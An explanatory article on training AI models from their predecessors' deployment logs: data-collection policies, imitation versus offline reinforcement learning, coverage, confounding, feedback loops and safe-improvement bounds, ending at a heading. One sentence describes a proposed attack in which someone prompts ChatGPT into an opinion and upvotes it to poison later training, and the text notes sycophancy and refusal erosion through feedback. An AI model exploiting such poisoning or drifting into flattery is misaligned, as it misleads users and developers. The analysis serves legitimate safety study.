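# Training AI models on the logs of their predecessors' deployed behavior

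## How a deployed model's logs train the next model

AI developers train each new model partly on records of how people used earlier ones. These records include chatbot conversations, coding sessions, ratings, and chatbot-written text that people later posted on the web. The older model is the predecessor, and the model trained on its records is the successor.

A company deploys a model and keeps a log of the situations that came up, the model's actions, and people's responses or other outcomes. Staff or software then select the records worth keeping, a step known as curation, and the company trains a successor on them. When the successor is deployed, it produces a new log. Each round of deployment, logging and retraining is one generation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists evaluation and improvement after deployment among the ordinary stages of developing its models. Recommender systems,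 the programs that choose which videos or products to show, went through many such rounds before chatbots existed.

A log differs from an ordinary dataset because the predecessor chose the actions recorded in it. The log doesn't record what would have happened if the predecessor had chosen other actions.

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "How much ibuprofen can I give her?" "She" may be a grown woman, a toddler or a dog, and ibuprofen is poisonous to dogs. The assistant can answer with the usual adult dose, ask who "she" is, or refuse and suggest asking a pharmacist. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For this question, the predecessor's policy might be to answer 80% of the time, ask 5% and refuse 15%.

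A language model is a policy too, over responses. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of how developers refine models after their initial training, write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

At each step, the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. A reply is then a series of several hundred actions, but one can also treat the whole reply as a single action, as in the ibuprofen case.

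A reward is a number that scores an outcome, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. It reflects only the part of the outcome that the log records. For example, a log may end with a user thanking the model for advice about their dog, even if the dog falls ill that night.

The survey sorts training methods by where the responses come from. In on-policy learning, the developer samples responses from the model being trained and computes feedback on them. In off-policy learning, the responses come from human experts, a stronger model, or "replayed traces from earlier policies". A predecessor's log consists of such traces, and the policy that generated them is called the behavior policy. Off-policy text can show a model behavior that it would not yet produce reliably, while on-policy training improves the model in the situations that its own behavior leads to. The distinction blurs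 when the cycle of deployment and retraining is fast, as with the code editor Cursor, whose makers retrain on users' reactions to the model they have just deployed.

### The routes by which logs return

A model's text can enter later training data even if nobody opens a chat log, because people paste chatbot answers into web pages and crawlers collect the pages. In a research agenda from the time of GPT-4, Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler inferred from GPT-3's wide use that GPT-4's training data probably contained text by GPT-3. The exposure has grown since. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the company's crawl from about March 2013 to May 2026, which includes more than three years when ChatGPT's text was common on the web. These pages are poor logs because they seldom include the prompt and usually don't show that a model wrote the answer.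 People also tend to post the outputs they liked, and no developer controls that selection.

Consumer chats make a much better record, because the company holds both sides of the exchange. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. Opting out applies only to new conversations. According to OpenAI's help page on its consumer services, the training material can include prompts, the model's responses, images and files. OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats or, by default, on anything from business accounts or the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model.

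Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted much the same arrangement in 2025. It had previously trained on consumer conversations only if users opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reported the change to training unless users opt out. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) extended retention to five years for users who allow training, compared with 30 days for those who do not, and excluded commercial and API use from the change. Five years is long enough for many releases, so logs from that period mix the behavior policies of several models. To work out how likely a given reply was, a developer must first know which model wrote it.

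The summaries of training content that developers publish under the EU's AI Act come closer to showing what a company did than its terms of service, which establish what it may do. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had trained the model on user interactions with the model itself, and "Yes" for interactions with its other products. It added that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent. The two answers are consistent if those users were talking to Astra's predecessors. Anthropic answered "Yes" to both questions in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5. It named chats and coding sessions that users had allowed it to use or had reported through feedback buttons, and added that it may include data from its employees' use of unreleased models.

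Both companies also trained on text that they had their existing models generate. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources. This synthetic data passes on a predecessor's habits as surely as chats do, though it involves no user and so captures no user's reaction. Both companies' summaries disclose the use of logs, but neither gives quantities, so a reader can't tell whether logs make up a tenth of the training text or a millionth. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation, criticizes Anthropic for describing its training data only at a high level, and the same criticism could fairly be made of OpenAI.

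People read some of the logged conversations before they are used for training. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. The aims included making the chatbot less sycophantic, or less prone to flattery and agreement, and stopping it from presenting itself as a person. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the instructions allow "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to…". Reviewers check whether a reply answers the prompt and look for condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". They do not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, and one said the rules keep changing and often conflict.

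Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it, like OpenAI, uses human review, and a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that its contractors "help improve training data quality". How the Lily ratings enter training is less clear. Cox describes contractors training ChatGPT, whereas Tech Times UK says they are part of OpenAI's evaluation process. Ratings can be used for either purpose. If the ratings are used in training, the details of the job matter a good deal. A reply that gives the adult dose of ibuprofen in a modest tone, without emojis, could score well even if "she" was a child. Where the rules changed between spring and autumn, two identical replies may have different scores, and the log would not show why.

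The remaining route uses users' reactions. A developer can turn a thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion or an abandoned chat into a reward and train the successor to earn more of it. The two big chatbot companies have published little about whether they do this. Anthropic says a chat can enter training when a user clicks a thumbs or feedback button. It separately mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning" (training that raises the probability of actions with high rewards), but does not say whether that data includes the button clicks. A thumbs-up may be a reward, or it may only mark the conversation as one the company is free to use.

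These rules also affect what the log contains. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026) reproduces a clause under which Anthropic uses opted-out users' conversations if its systems flagged them for safety review or the users reported them. Problematic conversations are therefore probably over-represented among those Anthropic keeps. Most business use is missing from both companies' logs, although businesses will use the successor too.

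### Imitating the log and learning from its outcomes

A developer can use a log in two different ways. One is imitation, which means training the successor to give the logged reply whenever the logged situation comes up. The standard objective raises the average log-probability of the recorded actions, and with enough data the best solution is the behavior policy. An imitator of the predecessor above would answer 80% of the time, ask 5% and refuse 15%. Imitation uses no reward, so a misleading reward can't spoil it, but the successor can't tell the predecessor's good replies from its bad ones and learns both. Small inaccuracies can also build up because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, each token becomes part of the text that conditions the next. In a long exchange, a slightly inaccurate copy may drift into situations that the predecessor never encountered, so the log has no examples of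 them.

The other approach is to learn from outcomes. Suppose users approved of 60% of the direct answers, 70% of the clarifying questions and 20% of the refusals. A successor that maximizes approval would then always ask a clarifying question, which the predecessor did only 5% of the time. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning when the learner has only a fixed log and cannot try actions itself. It can produce a successor better than its predecessor, which pure imitation can do only by accident. But while imitation keeps the predecessor's mistakes, learning from outcomes can introduce new ones. If the 70% comes from a few lucky cases, the successor will learn to ask because of that luck. If users disapprove of correct refusals, it will learn to stop refusing.

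Much of real practice falls somewhere between the two, because developers curate the logs. Suppose the developer keeps only the conversations that users approved of and trains the successor to imitate those. Each action's new probability is then proportional to its old probability times its chance of surviving the selection. For the ibuprofen question, the products are 0.80 × 0.60 for answering, 0.05 × 0.70 for asking a clarifying question and 0.15 × 0.20 for refusing. After rescaling, the successor answers 88% of the time, asks 6.4% and refuses 5.5%. The selection acts as a reward even though nobody specified one. Clarifying questions had the highest approval rate but rose only from 5% to 6.4%, because the predecessor rarely asked them.

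### Coverage, confounding and feedback loops

Coverage is how often the log contains the situations and actions that the successor's policy would produce. Suppose the predecessor asked "who is she?" in two of 400 conversations where the person had mentioned a dog earlier. A successor that would ask half the time gives that action a probability of 0.5, compared with the predecessor's 0.005. The ratio, 100, is the importance weight, and an analyst who wants to predict the successor's results from the predecessor's log multiplies each logged outcome by it. Two people's reactions then count as two hundred, and if one of the two was just in a bad mood, the estimated approval drops from 100% to 50%. If the predecessor had never asked, there would be nothing to reweight, and more years of its logs would not help. A log with hardly any clarifying questions also has hardly any examples of how people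 reply to them or what the assistant should do next. Exploration, which means deliberately taking actions of uncertain value to learn about them, would fill the gap, but it requires trying those actions on real people.

Confounding can mislead even when the log has many examples of every action. It arises when something missing from the log influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose half the people who ask about ibuprofen are nurses, and the predecessor can tell from notes on what each user has said before. Nurses approve of 80% of direct answers and 85% of clarifying questions. Everyone else approves of 40% and 50%. Asking is better for both groups. But the predecessor answers nurses directly nine times in ten and asks the others a question nine times in ten, so if the notes are missing, the log shows 76% approval for answers and 53.5% for questions. The successor learns to stop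 asking, and more data only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Logs could realistically lack such notes. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Project Lily's reviewers see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, but OpenAI first runs a filter that strips personal information. Removing a user's occupation protects the user, but it may also remove the one fact that explains why the predecessor acted as it did.

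A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model shapes the data that trains it or its successor, and its effects take more than one generation to appear. If the curation above is repeated with the same approval rates, refusals fall from 15% to 5.5%, then to 1.9%, then to 0.6%. Nobody decided to eliminate refusals, but nearly all of them disappear, including those that kept dogs alive. Pope and his co-authors argued that any mild preference in a model could grow in this way. They offered the narrow style of ChatGPT's poems as a possible case, in which a model that treats one style as good writing uses it, is rewarded for it, and uses it more. They also described a possible attack, in which someone prompts ChatGPT into expressing an opinion and then upvotes the reply, hoping that OpenAI will train on the exchange. They argued for these mechanisms without measuring them, but experimenters have since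 put language models through several rounds of similar deployment and curation. Users may also adapt to the model. If the assistant always answers at once, they may stop mentioning who the ibuprofen is for, and the next log will then contain fewer of the details that would have led a careful model to ask.

### What "safely" can mean

Whether a successor can learn safely from its predecessor's logs depends on the standard of safety. The least demanding standard requires the successor's expected reward, over the situations it will meet, to be at least as high as the predecessor's. Because a log is finite, this can be guaranteed only with some stated probability, such as 95%. Since the standard is an average, improvements in some cases can also offset harm in others. A successor could meet it by pleasing many more people with crisp answers, even if it told a few more dog owners the adult human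 dose of a drug.

Developers can instead set a limit on harm, for example that no more than one conversation in 100,000 may end with a dangerous dose. Improvements elsewhere then can't make up for harm above the limit, but a successor that refuses every medical question would meet it while being much less useful than the model it replaced. Developers may well want to require both that the successor stays within the limit and that it is at least as useful as its predecessor. Checking either condition requires logs that measure the relevant outcome, and thumbs and style ratings may not reliably show how often users are poisoned.

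In the most demanding sense, the successor must be free of the predecessor's hidden faults. Suppose the predecessor gave the adult dose whenever the question came in Portuguese, even when the patient was a child. Users thanked it and left, reviewers saw no obvious mistake, and the conversations were logged as approved. A perfect copy of that predecessor would be no worse on average and would stay within any limit on harm that the predecessor had met, but it would still have the fault. Comparing the two models on the logged rewards would not expose the fault, because the log records those replies as successes.

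## Theory: what a log cannot teach about untried actions

Suppose the predecessor refused every question about a child's dose of ibuprofen. Its log holds 200,000 such conversations, and users approved of 20% of the refusals. The developer wants to know whether the successor should answer instead. It could be that 90% of answers would have turned out well, or that only 30% would have, because many parents would have given the child's weight in pounds where the model expected kilograms. The log would be the same either way, because the predecessor never answered and so nobody made that mistake.

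The reason is visible in the probability of the log, which is a product over its conversations. Write x for the situation, a for the action, r for the reward and π_old for the predecessor's policy. Each conversation contributes

p(x) × π_old(a | x) × p(r | x, a)

The last factor, the chance of each reward, appears only for actions that the predecessor took. Changing the success rate of answers from 90% to 30% therefore leaves the probability of every possible log unchanged. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. Any method that uses only the log must give the same estimate whether the true rate is 90% or 30%. An estimate of 60% would be off by 30 points in either case, and any other estimate would be further off in one of them. Logging another million refusals would only give a more precise estimate of how people react to refusals.

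The gap may matter little on average. If 2% of conversations ask for a child's dose and rewards run from 0 to 1, the missing outcomes leave the successor's average reward uncertain by 0.02. A developer who cares about the average may accept that. But the log can't establish that the successor meets a limit of one dangerous dose per 100,000 conversations, because the untried answers could add anywhere from 0 to 2,000. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases, and ranks missing outcomes by how much ambiguity each would remove relative to the cost of collecting it. Better statistics can narrow the range only so far, because the remaining uncertainty comes from outcomes that nobody observed.

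### Selective labels

Researchers encountered this problem in courts and banks before chatbots existed. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge grants release. The judge's choices therefore determine which outcomes, or labels, enter the data. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system that people want to improve.

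The usual corrections for unrepresentative samples give more weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones, so they need some such cases to exist. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that these corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes strict overlap to get a single number instead of a range. Strict overlap means that every kind of case has at least some minimum chance of having its outcome observed. The paper also assumes that, among cases with the same recorded facts, chance alone determines which outcomes are missing. Confounding would violate this second assumption.

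Judges differ in leniency, so court records may include similar defendants whom one judge detained and another released. A chatbot's logs lack this variation between decision-makers because the chatbot applies one policy to everybody. Its developer may still have logs from an older model that answered the question, and those would provide the missing comparison if users and their questions have not changed much since.

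Retraining alone doesn't add the missing actions to the log. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes an AI system that scores its possible actions and executes only those that pass a threshold. An action's share of the training data is proportional to how often it comes up multiplied by its chance of passing. If the system wrongly scores a useful action as worthless, it blocks the action, never observes the outcome and never corrects the score. Adding randomness to the choice among actions that passed doesn't cause the system to execute the blocked ones.

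*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a worked example. A decision-maker scores each applicant as θ times a feature x and accepts anyone who scores at least zero. With any positive θ, only applicants with x = 1 are accepted, and all of them have the good outcome. Raising θ always reduces the training loss on those applicants, so retraining pushes θ to the largest value allowed. The rejected applicants have no influence on the result.

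### Importance weights and coverage

Where the predecessor did try an action, even rarely, importance weights can correct for how often it did so. With π_new for the successor's policy, the weighted average is right in expectation because the predecessor's probabilities cancel:

Σₐ π_old(a | x) × [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] × r(x, a) = Σₐ π_new(a | x) × r(x, a)

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) stresses that the cancellation works only if π_old is above zero wherever π_new is. Suppose the successor would answer 90% of child-dose questions and refuse 10%. The log contains only refusals, each with a weight of 0.1 and with an average approval of 0.2, so the estimated approval is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 however good or bad the answers would be. The calculation runs normally, but an analyst can catch the error by averaging the weights, which should give 1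 and here gives 0.1.

A task of several steps calls for a measure that also takes account of the situations a policy leads to. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the concentrability coefficient. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy π would spend in situation s taking action a, with later steps counting for less, and let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the log. The coefficient C^π is the smallest number for which

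d(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C^π for every s and a

The earlier assistant answered the ambiguous ibuprofen question 80% of the time, asked a clarifying question 5% of the time and refused 15% of the time. If that question were the only situation, a policy of always answering would have a coefficient of 1.25, always refusing about 6.7, and always asking 20. A perfect copy of the predecessor has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible. For an action the predecessor never took, the coefficient is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey, observes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

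It is demanding to require that the log cover every policy a learner might choose, so that the largest coefficient among them is moderate, but a learner that simply picks the action with the best average does need this. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a case in which the best action always earns 0.5 and makes up most of the log, while each of the others earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the log holds only one trial of some poor action and that trial succeeded, the action's average is 1 and the learner chooses it. They prove that for any log of at least 500 entries there is a problem in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data and this learner still loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward.

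Coverage of a single good policy is a much weaker requirement, and it is enough for a pessimistic learner, which scores an action by a low estimate of its value when the log has few examples of it. In a problem with one situation, such a learner falls short of the best action by at most about √(C*/N), where N is the number of log entries and C* is the best action's coefficient. By this formula, learning that asking is best (C* = 20) takes 16 times as much data as learning that answering is best (C* = 1.25). Jiang and Xie add that if the log doesn't cover the best policy, a pessimistic learner can still compete with the best policy the log does cover.

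The difference between the two requirements grows very large for long tasks. Jiang and Xie take a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and ten steps there are 1,024 paths, and no log can bring the largest coefficient below 1,024, however it is spread across them. A log that concentrates on one good path can give that path a coefficient near 1. A predecessor's log resembles this concentrated kind. It covers the predecessor's usual actions well but the alternatives badly, and the learner cannot add to that coverage. Steier therefore recommends estimating coverage before attempting any improvement and, where coverage is poor, holding back deployment until someone collects more data.

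### When good coverage is still not enough

Good coverage and a model that can represent the truth are enough for ordinary prediction, but Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that they don't guarantee a learner can find a near-best policy from a reasonable number of logged examples. The learner in their proof is given a set of candidate value functions (functions that give the expected future reward of each action in each situation) and knows that one of them is correct. There are only two actions and two candidate functions, and the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. Even so, with S possible situations, any algorithm that sees fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) examples does substantially worse than the best policy on some problem of this kind. With 10³⁰ situations, which is few for text, that is on the order of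 10¹⁰ examples.

Checking a value function means comparing its value for one situation with the reward plus its value for the next situation, averaged over everything that might come next. Choosing between two functions is hard when situations almost never repeat, because the log then has only one continuation for each. The squared mismatch includes both the function's error and noise from which continuation happened to occur. The amount of noise depends on the function, so the wrong candidate can have the smaller mismatch. Jiang and Xie call this the double-sampling problem. A simulator could return to the same situation and draw a second continuation, which is impossible with a log.

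Foster and colleagues attribute their result to what they call over-coverage, meaning that their log includes situations no policy could reach, which create spurious correlations with the situations that matter. A deployment log contains only situations that some policy did reach, so this version of the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. They therefore proved a second version for data from real policies, in which the number of examples must grow either as a power of S or exponentially in the coefficient or the length of the task. The difficulty in this version comes from situations that are common at one stage of a task and unreachable at others.

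Stronger assumptions can restore the guarantee. The standard one, Bellman completeness, requires that looking one step ahead from any function in the class gives another function in the class. Jiang and Xie point out that adding functions to a class can break this assumption. A larger model may therefore satisfy it less well than a smaller one, whereas in ordinary prediction a developer whose model fits badly can try a larger one.

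These are worst cases, and they arise only when there is a sequence of decisions. If a developer treats a whole reply as one action with an immediate reward, each reward is direct evidence about the reply that received it, and there is no later value to check.

### The cost of long tasks

In a task of several steps, the importance weight of the whole record is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose an agent fixes a program in 20 steps, and at each step the successor is twice as likely as the predecessor to take the logged action. The product is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, even though the disagreement at each step is modest. A predecessor that chose between two actions by coin flip at every step would follow any given 20-step route about once in a million sessions, so a log of 100,000 sessions would have about a 9% chance of containing it.

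Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon, where the horizon H is the number of steps. If the weight at each step is at most C_A, the error of an estimate from n records can be as large as about √(C_A^H / n) times the range of the rewards. This bound stays moderate only if the policies differ by at most roughly 1/H at each step. For a 500-token reply, a weight of 1.05 at every token gives a product of about 39 billion, while a weight of 1.002 gives 2.7. A developer evaluating a successor this way must therefore keep it very close to its predecessor.

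Some of this difficulty comes from the method of weighting whole sequences. Jiang and Xie describe a task with two actions and a single situation, which recurs after every action. Weighting whole sequences gives estimates too noisy to be useful there, even though a log of moderate size contains enough trials of each action to evaluate any policy. Methods that detect when different sequences pass through the same situation can pool the outcomes recorded there.

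Pooling has its own limit, though. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many episodes (complete runs of a task) a learner needs if somebody must fix the logging policy before collection starts. The learner may use any algorithm, and the logging policy may be the best one that anyone could choose without knowing the task. With A actions and S situations, finding a policy within ε of the best still takes on the order of

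A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes. For four actions, ten steps and at least eleven situations, the first factor is 4¹⁰, again 1,048,576. Getting within 0.1 of the best multiplies that by 100, to about 105 million episodes, leaving out a constant and a factor for the desired confidence. If either the number of situations or the number of steps stays small, so does the exponent. With five situations it is 4, and the same accuracy takes about 25,600 episodes.

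The proof uses a kind of combination lock with ten stages. At each stage, one action out of four leads on and the others lead to a dead end, and the reward that matters comes after the last stage. Random logging gets through about once in a million episodes. The log therefore has plenty of examples of the first stage but almost none of the tenth, which leaves almost nothing to pool at the later stages. A learner that can act for itself finds the whole combination within about thirty attempts, because once it finds the first correct action it can repeat it and experiment at the second stage. For general tasks, Steier estimates that learning by acting takes about S × A × H³/ε² episodes. At 20 steps, with 21 situations and the same accuracy, that comes to 67 million episodes, compared with 110 trillion from a fixed log.

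Uniformly random choice is the best logging policy for such locks, but deployed models' choices are far from random. Xiao and colleagues show that for other policies, the factor A at each stage becomes 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest action. A predecessor that gave the needed action a probability of 1% at each of ten stages would complete the sequence on average once in 10²⁰ episodes.

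Xiao and colleagues prove that the exponential data requirement remains even when the logging policy is good, as a deployed predecessor's presumably is. Suppose the predecessor is already within 2ε of the best possible policy and the developer wants to halve that gap. The remaining improvement may depend on one particular sequence of actions. Knowing that the predecessor is nearly optimal limits how much that sequence could be worth, but doesn't help the developer find it. For example, an agent that repairs most programs with a safe, familiar routine may never have tried the unusual sequence that would repair a few more.

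Xiao and colleagues complain that promising results on fixed logs nearly always come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider unrealistic. Such data seems more realistic for successors of commercial models, whose predecessors are often roughly policies of that kind. Their theorem also concerns the worst case, and many real tasks, unlike a combination lock, give clues along the way. For example, a programmer's failed test usually shows which part failed.

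Logs often discard such clues. A coding session may end with one thumbs-up, or with a record of whether the user kept the code. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied logs with a single score for each episode. When that score reflects the sum of the rewards over H steps, learning a policy within ε of the best may take on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes, even with good coverage. For 20 steps worth up to one point each, learning a policy within one point of the best takes about 160,000 episodes, some 400 times as many as with a reward at every step. If a task counts as a success only when every step succeeds, any learner may need about 2^H episodes, or a million for 20 steps, because a failure doesn't show which step went wrong. This holds even when every action has a predictable effect and coverage is good. Recording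 the outcomes of individual steps can therefore help far more than recording additional sessions.

### Fresh data from each new model

The bounds for fixed logs assume that collection stops before learning begins, but developers deploy successors and collect new logs from them. Kim, Yun and colleagues proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (January 2026) that this can greatly reduce the amount of data needed.

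They studied direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using the original model as a reference. In the fixed-log version, all pairs come from the original model. In the repeated version, the current model writes a batch of pairs, a judge picks the better reply in each, the developer updates the model, and the updated model writes the next batch.

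The first batch locates the target policy only roughly. But if the batch is large enough, the updated model lies in a smaller region around the target, where every policy covers the target better than the original guarantee. The next batch is therefore more informative, and the region shrinks again. Kim and colleagues call this coverage improvement. It involves no deliberate exploration, only generating each new batch with the newest model.

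Let C be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within the starting distance R, and ε the error the developer will accept. The fixed log needs at least on the order of C/ε² pairs. Repeated collection needs on the order of the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε). If C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, then, leaving out constants and smaller factors, the fixed log needs a million pairs and repeated collection about 39,000. At ε = 0.01, the figures are 100 million and 250,000.

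The advantage depends on several assumptions:

- The judge is exact. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one reply depends on the difference between the two replies' true rewards, so that a difference of 1 gives a 73% preference. Individual choices may be noisy, but they can't lean consistently in the wrong direction.
- Each batch exceeds a threshold proportional to C. The general upper bound on C is e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5 and 485 million for R = 10.
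- The target policy belongs to the class that the developer is training. For the main theorem this class is simple: the logarithm of each reply's probability shifts by a weighted sum of known features.
- The target's own replies vary in every direction that the features can measure, and coverage changes smoothly enough with distance from the target.

The requirement that the judge be exact matters most for deployment logs. Kim and colleagues note that if the judge is wrong, the model converges to the judge's preferences. If users mark down correct refusals, better coverage would only make the model drift away from refusing faster. Ordinary logs also rarely record a choice between two replies to the same prompt.

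The method also measures every update against the original model. A developer who trains each generation from the last might use the predecessor as the reference instead. Kim and colleagues warn against this because it counts the same reward again in each round. After K rounds, the policy is proportional to the original one times exp(K × reward/γ), where γ sets how strongly training holds the model to its reference. As K grows, all the probability moves to the replies with the highest reward.

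Fresh data does not avoid the original gap either. Both versions still depend on the initial coverage term C, because their first batch comes from the original model. If that model answers child-dose questions once in a million times, a batch of 10,000 such questions will probably contain no answers for the second model to learn from. Kim and colleagues propose a designed mixture, in which half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a distribution of prompts and replies that the developer computes beforehand to cover all the features. Under their assumptions, the mixture removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. This is a form of exploration, and a developer could show the designed replies to paid judges before letting any parent rely on them.

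### What carries over to language models

Non-identifiability carries over in full to language models, because it doesn't depend on how the model works. A language model gives almost every reply some tiny probability, so the predecessor's chance of answering was perhaps not exactly zero. But in a log of 200,000 conversations, a one-in-a-billion chance is effectively zero, and many systems cut off unlikely tokens when they generate text, which can remove even that chance.

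The formula for importance weights also carries over if the developer can still compute the old model's probabilities. The exponential bounds transfer less directly. In a conversation the situation is the whole text so far, which hardly ever recurs, so the number of situations sets no useful limit. The developer already knows what happens when a model writes a token, because the token is added to the text. The unknown part is how people, programs and websites respond, and a single reply involves little of that. Xiao and colleagues note that for one-step choices passive logs work about as well as active collection. Their bound matters more for agents that take dozens of actions, each affecting the next.

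The proof by Kim and colleagues covers a class of models much simpler than large neural networks. It gives a plausible explanation of why fresh data helps, and they report that fresh data did help in experiments on practical alignment tasks. However, the sample sizes in the theorem don't indicate how many conversations a company needs.

Language models can generalize, unlike the tables of separate situations in much of this theory. A successor may never have seen its predecessor answer a question about a child's dose, but it has read medical texts and seen answers about adults, and it can infer what a good answer would look like. Part of the theory allows for this: Jiang and Xie describe a form of coverage that applies to features instead of individual actions, and its coefficient can be finite even when the ordinary one is infinite. The log then needs to contain each relevant feature, but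 not every combination of features.

Whether that helps depends on how the features combine. Suppose general advice without a dose earns 0.5 for adults and 0.4 for children, and answers with a dose earn 0.7 for adults. If the effects simply add, a dose adds 0.2, and an answer with a child's dose should earn 0.6. But if parents often confuse pounds with kilograms, it might earn 0.1. Both possibilities fit the log perfectly, so something other than the log will determine which one the successor learns. In longer tasks, even assuming that effects add may not be enough. Foster and colleagues cite a result by Amortila and others in which the log covers all the features of a problem with two situations, yet even infinitely many examples don't determine the best policy.

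A guess based on generalization is probably correct for many refused requests. A developer can check it against medical references, expert judges or a small supervised trial, but not against the predecessor's 200,000 refusals.

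## Theory: guaranteeing that the successor is no worse

A log can't show what untried actions would have done, but it covers the predecessor's own behavior as well as any data could. A developer can therefore aim for a successor that is no worse than the model it replaces, rather than for the best possible policy. Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for methods that limit how far the successor may move beyond what the log supports. Some methods score actions pessimistically, some test a finished candidate before release, and others copy the predecessor wherever the log has few examples.

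Suppose 1,000 people asked a new assistant the ambiguous ibuprofen question. It gave a dose 920 times, asked who the drug was for 70 times, and linked to a dosing chart 10 times. Users approved of 60% of the doses, 80% of the questions and 90% of the charts. A learner that picks the response with the highest average approval would always link to the chart, even though that average is based on only ten people's reactions.

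### Pessimistic estimates

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each average and picks the action with the highest result. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty

b(a) = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) )

where N(a) is the number of times the log contains action a, A is the number of actions, and δ sets the chance of error that the developer accepts. With δ = 0.05, the penalties are 0.05 for doses, 0.18 for questions and 0.49 for charts. The scores become 0.55, 0.62 and 0.41, so the learner asks who the drug is for. If users had approved of only 70% of the questions, that score would have been 0.52 and the learner would have given the dose.

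The guarantee compares the chosen action with any action that the log covers. Let C be that action's concentrability coefficient, here one divided by its share of the log. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the N entries are independent, with N at least 8C ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the chosen action falls short of the other by at most

2 √( C ln(2A/δ) / N )

With 90% confidence, the shortfall is at most 0.14 compared with always giving the dose and at most 0.52 compared with always asking. "No worse" therefore means worse than the common action by at most some margin, and halving that margin takes four times as much data.

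With a margin that large, a pessimistic learner can do much worse than its predecessor. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) tested one such learner on a simulated grid where the predecessor often reached a goal in the corner. The learner stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, instead of going to the goal.

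Jiang and Xie describe a remedy in which the learner is pessimistic about the difference between the successor and its predecessor. The learner considers every model of the environment that fits the log. It scores each candidate policy by how much better it does than the predecessor in the model where that comparison is least favorable, and picks the candidate with the highest score. The predecessor scores exactly zero against itself, so if it is among the candidates, the winner scores at least zero. The successor is then never worse on average, provided that the true environment is one of the models considered. As Guo (2026) notes in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, a pessimistic score is only a decision rule unless statistical assumptions make it a valid lower bound.

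Nobody can search every plausible environment for a large neural network, so developers commonly penalize the logarithm of the importance weight to keep the successor near the behavior policy. Jiang and Xie consider this penalty weak. It only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2, when the weight rises from 100 to 10,000. They cite research on language models in which such penalties alone failed to keep the policy within the data.

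Some training methods are pessimistic without an explicit penalty. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) analyzes methods that train a reasoning model on an older policy's outputs without importance weights. With the right reward scaling, these methods make good samples more likely without shifting probability exponentially toward the samples with the highest observed rewards. Other scalings can remove this protection.

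### Testing a candidate before release

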